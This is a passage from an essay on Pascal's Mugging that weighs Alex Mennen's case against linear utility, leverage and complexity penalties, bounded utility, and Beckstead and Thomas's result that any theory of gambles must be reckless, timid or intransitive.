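Alex Mennen, another participant in the LessWrong discussions, argued in 2017 that the mistake is in the utilities, and revised the argument in *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*. He argues against the linear utility hypothesis, the idea that n copies of a good thing are n times as good as one copy, whatever else exists. Anyone who rejects it can deny that a googolplex lives are worth a googolplex times as much as one.

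To show that most people do reject it, Mennen offers a choice. Humanity can grow into a civilisation of 10^100 happy people for certain, or it can take a 10 per cent chance of 10^102 people and a 90 per cent chance of immediate extinction. The gamble has ten times the expected number of lives, but he thinks almost everyone would call it crazy. One reader replied that extinction is worse than merely having no people, and that the gamble loses if extinction is as bad as losing more than 10^101 lives. Mennen answered that any fixed penalty for extinction becomes negligible if the populations are large enough. Another reader suggested that although people know the second population is a hundred times larger, the two feel almost equal because the exponents are so close. Mennen accepted that people are often insensitive to scale, but couldn't believe he ought to take this gamble.

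His example is good evidence against linear utility but doesn't show that utility has a ceiling. If utility grows with the number of digits in the population, it has no upper limit, yet the certain civilisation is worth about 100 and the gamble only about 10. With a 400-bit complexity penalty, this utility function would even justify refusing an offer of a googolplex lives. It would not justify refusing 3↑↑↑3 lives, because the number of digits in 3↑↑↑3 is itself a tower of threes only one layer shorter.

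Mennen uses the mugging itself to argue that utility is bounded. If utility is unbounded, then for any fixed probability, however small, some prize is large enough that a chance at it is worth five dollars. Someone who would refuse to pay for any prize at that probability must therefore have a bounded utility function. Yudkowsky answers that his probability isn't fixed, because it falls as the prize grows. The dispute then depends on whether anyone really believes that the probability is as low as 1/3↑↑↑3.

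Mennen thinks the penalty is not a justified belief. He imagines that the mugger, after showing overwhelming evidence, adds that if his story about the 3↑↑↑3 lives is true, then so is some unrelated and improbable claim. Mennen expects that most people would think they had learned something about that claim and, if they later had the chance, would consider betting on it at good odds. An agent that still gave the mugger's story a probability near 1/3↑↑↑3 would have learned nothing. But a mugger who really is a Matrix Lord might lie about the lives and still know the truth about the other claim, so a willingness to bet doesn't prove that the listener believes in the lives.

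Mennen also proposes a minimum for probabilities of about one in 10^(10^26), Yudkowsky's estimate of the strongest evidence a person could receive. If an agent initially gives a claim a lower probability than that, nothing it sees can change its mind. A reader objected that in a lottery with 10^(10^27) tickets, each ticket's chance of winning would be below the minimum. Mennen replied that this is true of an ideal lottery, but that a real machine has a higher chance of drawing a particular number, such as 3, because it might not work as advertised. With this minimum, an agent has to either limit its utilities or pay the mugger.

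### Does choosing a policy defeat the penalty?

Mennen's other objection is that an agent should choose the policy with the best expected result before it knows which situation it is in. Suppose there are N copies of the listener, and a Matrix Lord will approach one of them and kill the rest unless that copy pays. A policy of paying would save nearly N lives. The copy who meets the Lord is in a very rare position, but that doesn't reduce the number of lives the policy saves.

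Readers pointed out that he had left out worlds with N copies and no Lord. If one copy in 10 billion meets a swindler in such a world, a policy of paying loses five dollars N/10^10 times. These worlds are far more probable than worlds with an honest Lord, so the expected losses outweigh the expected value of the lives saved.

Mennen accepted this but added larger worlds to the calculation. There might be N² copies, N of whom each meet an honest Lord with power over N others. A policy of paying would then save about N² lives, which outweighs the losses in the world of N copies. Adding a world of N² copies who meet only swindlers reverses the answer again, and adding a world of N³ copies with more honest Lords reverses it once more. Mennen compared the result to the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which does not converge. Pairing each Lord's world with an ordinary world of the same size always favours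 refusal, but expected utility theory does not require this pairing.

An agent can't avoid the penalty's trouble under the self-indication assumption (SIA) by adopting SSA for its beliefs if it still adds up everyone's welfare. In Mennen's example, there is an equal chance that one or two people exist, and everyone may bet that there are two. If there are two, both win, so an agent that wants the highest total winnings should risk up to $2 to win $1. Those are the 2 to 1 odds that SIA gives, while SSA gives even odds. Linear concern for people therefore leads the agent to bet as if it accepted SIA.

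In 2017 Mennen concluded that linear utility requires paying the mugger, but he now concludes that it gives no answer. He makes a partial exception for an agent who cares about people according to weights with a finite total, as in Dai's proposal or Yudkowsky's multiverse. If the agent has a weight of 10^-100 and everyone together has a weight of 1, no mugger can threaten a loss greater than 10^100 times the value of the agent's own life. A Matrix Lord with a prior of 2^-400 is then too improbable to matter, for the same reason that the complexity penalty was enough to offset a threat to a googol lives.

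Mennen still doubts that this rescues linear utility. Nobody has strong evidence that such weights are a real feature of the universe, and an agent unsure whether they are also needs preferences for the case where they aren't. If the weights are only a matter of preference, he sees no reason to care more about an experience in one part of the universe than in another. A commenter on his post added that an infinite universe might look the same everywhere, in which case no finite description could pick out any one place in it.

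### Is bounded utility a patch too?

A ceiling on utility chosen only to avoid giving in to muggers could also be called a patch, but defenders of a ceiling have other reasons for it. The statistician Leonard Savage listed conditions for consistent preferences and proved that an agent that meets them acts as if it had a utility function. Those conditions also imply that the function is bounded. An older theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern allows unbounded utility, but it guarantees only that the function describes choices between gambles with finitely many outcomes.

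Neel Krishnaswami, a commenter on *Pascal's Mugging*, cited a related result by the philosopher Vann McGee. If an agent has unbounded utility and considers infinitely many states of the world possible, someone can offer it a set of bets that it will accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Krishnaswami thought the agent would lose nothing by giving up unbounded utility, because one can replace any utility f with f/(f + 1), which never reaches 1 and ranks outcomes in the same order.

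That is true of certain outcomes but not of gambles. Suppose one outcome has a utility of 1 and another has a utility of 3. A 50 per cent chance of the second, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 1.5, so it beats the first. After the replacement, the outcomes are worth 1/2 and 3/4, and the gamble is worth only 3/8, so the agent now prefers the first outcome for certain. A bounded function therefore expresses different values, and someone who adopts one has to be willing to hold those values.

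Yudkowsky wasn't willing to accept bounded utility. When a commenter wrote that killing 3↑↑↑↑↑3 puppies doesn't feel much worse than killing 3↑↑↑↑3, Yudkowsky awarded him a mock prize for "Scope Insensitivity". An agent whose utility is bounded and already near its minimum is almost indifferent between the two outcomes. How much such an agent values saving one life can also depend on how many people live in distant galaxies, since a large population may already have brought its utility close to the maximum.

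### The choice every theory faces

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that theories other than expected utility face these difficulties too. Any way of ranking gambles must be reckless, timid or intransitive. Under a reckless theory, it is better to give up a sure benefit, however good, for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. Under a timid theory, it is better to refuse a slight increase in risk, however much the prize grows. An intransitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

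A series of trades shows why. An agent is at first certain to save a thousand lives. Each trade lowers the chance of success by 1 per cent of its current value and multiplies the number of lives by a thousand.

| Trades accepted | Chance of success | Lives saved if it succeeds | Highest prior the leverage penalty allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10^3 | 1 in 10 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 10^303 | 1 in 10^301 |
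| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 10^3,003 | 1 in 10^3,001 |
| 5,000 | 1.5 × 10^-22 | 10^15,003 | 1 in 10^15,001 |

Each trade looks very favourable. If the agent accepts them all and its preferences are transitive, it must prefer the last gamble to the thousand lives. An agent with bounded utility stops trading once the lives are worth more than 99 per cent of its maximum utility, because no further gain can make up for losing 1 per cent of the chance.

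The last column shows how the leverage penalty fits in. Philosophers call a response "dogmatic" if it keeps the agent's credence in enormous payoffs so low that the agent never believes anyone who offers the later gambles. Such a response doesn't refute Beckstead and Thomas, whose argument takes the probabilities as given. An agent that counts lives linearly and applies the penalty is still reckless, because it would take the last gamble if it were sure of the odds, even though the penalty makes it nearly impossible for the agent to become sure.

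Even in practice, the penalty doesn't prevent all reckless choices. An agent that has concluded from its observations that it is an early human can believe that 10^80 centuries of life depend on its generation. Offered a choice between saving eight billion lives for certain and raising the probability of that future by 10^-60, it would choose the latter, because the expected gain is 10^20 centuries of life.

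A dogmatist can answer the charge of motivated reasoning by pointing to the complexity penalty, which we also adopt before seeing any evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads 99 times in a row. If every sequence of 100 tosses was equally probable at the start, the next toss is still as likely to be tails as heads. An agent can learn from the first 99 tosses only if it favoured simple patterns in advance, and it can't justify that preference by the past success of simple patterns without circular reasoning. If we may still adopt the complexity penalty because we need it to learn, perhaps we may also adopt the leverage penalty because we need it to make decisions.

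The comparison helps, but the same reasoning would justify too many other priors and penalties. A prior that favours simplicity everywhere except in one bizarre case would also let us learn. If the agent already has a complexity penalty, a further penalty of 1/N² would make the sums converge just as well as 1/N, and so would refusing to believe in more than 10^100 people. Usefulness gives no reason to prefer one of these to the others, whereas Hanson's argument does supply a particular limit.

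Other dogmatists base their prior on experience. They might assume that the effects of their actions follow a bell curve around zero. But a bell curve gives a chance of only about 10^-2,174 to an effect a hundred times its standard deviation. Someone with this prior could never believe she had developed a vaccine that saved millions. The leverage penalty is far milder, because it makes influence over a hundred times as many people only about a hundred times less probable.

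Ignoring every probability below some threshold is simpler, but small risks add up. If the threshold is one in a million, an agent will ignore a one-in-two-million risk of death each time it arises. After 10,000 such risks, it has had about a 0.5 per cent chance of dying. It could add the risks up before applying the threshold, but it would need a rule for which ones to group. The agent would also be timid at the threshold, where the slightest fall in probability makes a chance at any prize worthless to it.

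*Against Expected Utility* argues that paying the mugger isn't a consistent choice even for an agent that accepts unbounded utility and rejects every penalty, because there is always a less probable hypothesis that promises much more. The agent would always have reason to keep its five dollars for a better offer. Infinite rewards make matters worse, because the rival gods of Pascal's wager could reward any action. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* points out that this includes giving all one's money to a charity that does evil. Every action then has the same infinite expected utility, so the agent has no more reason to pay the mugger than to refuse.
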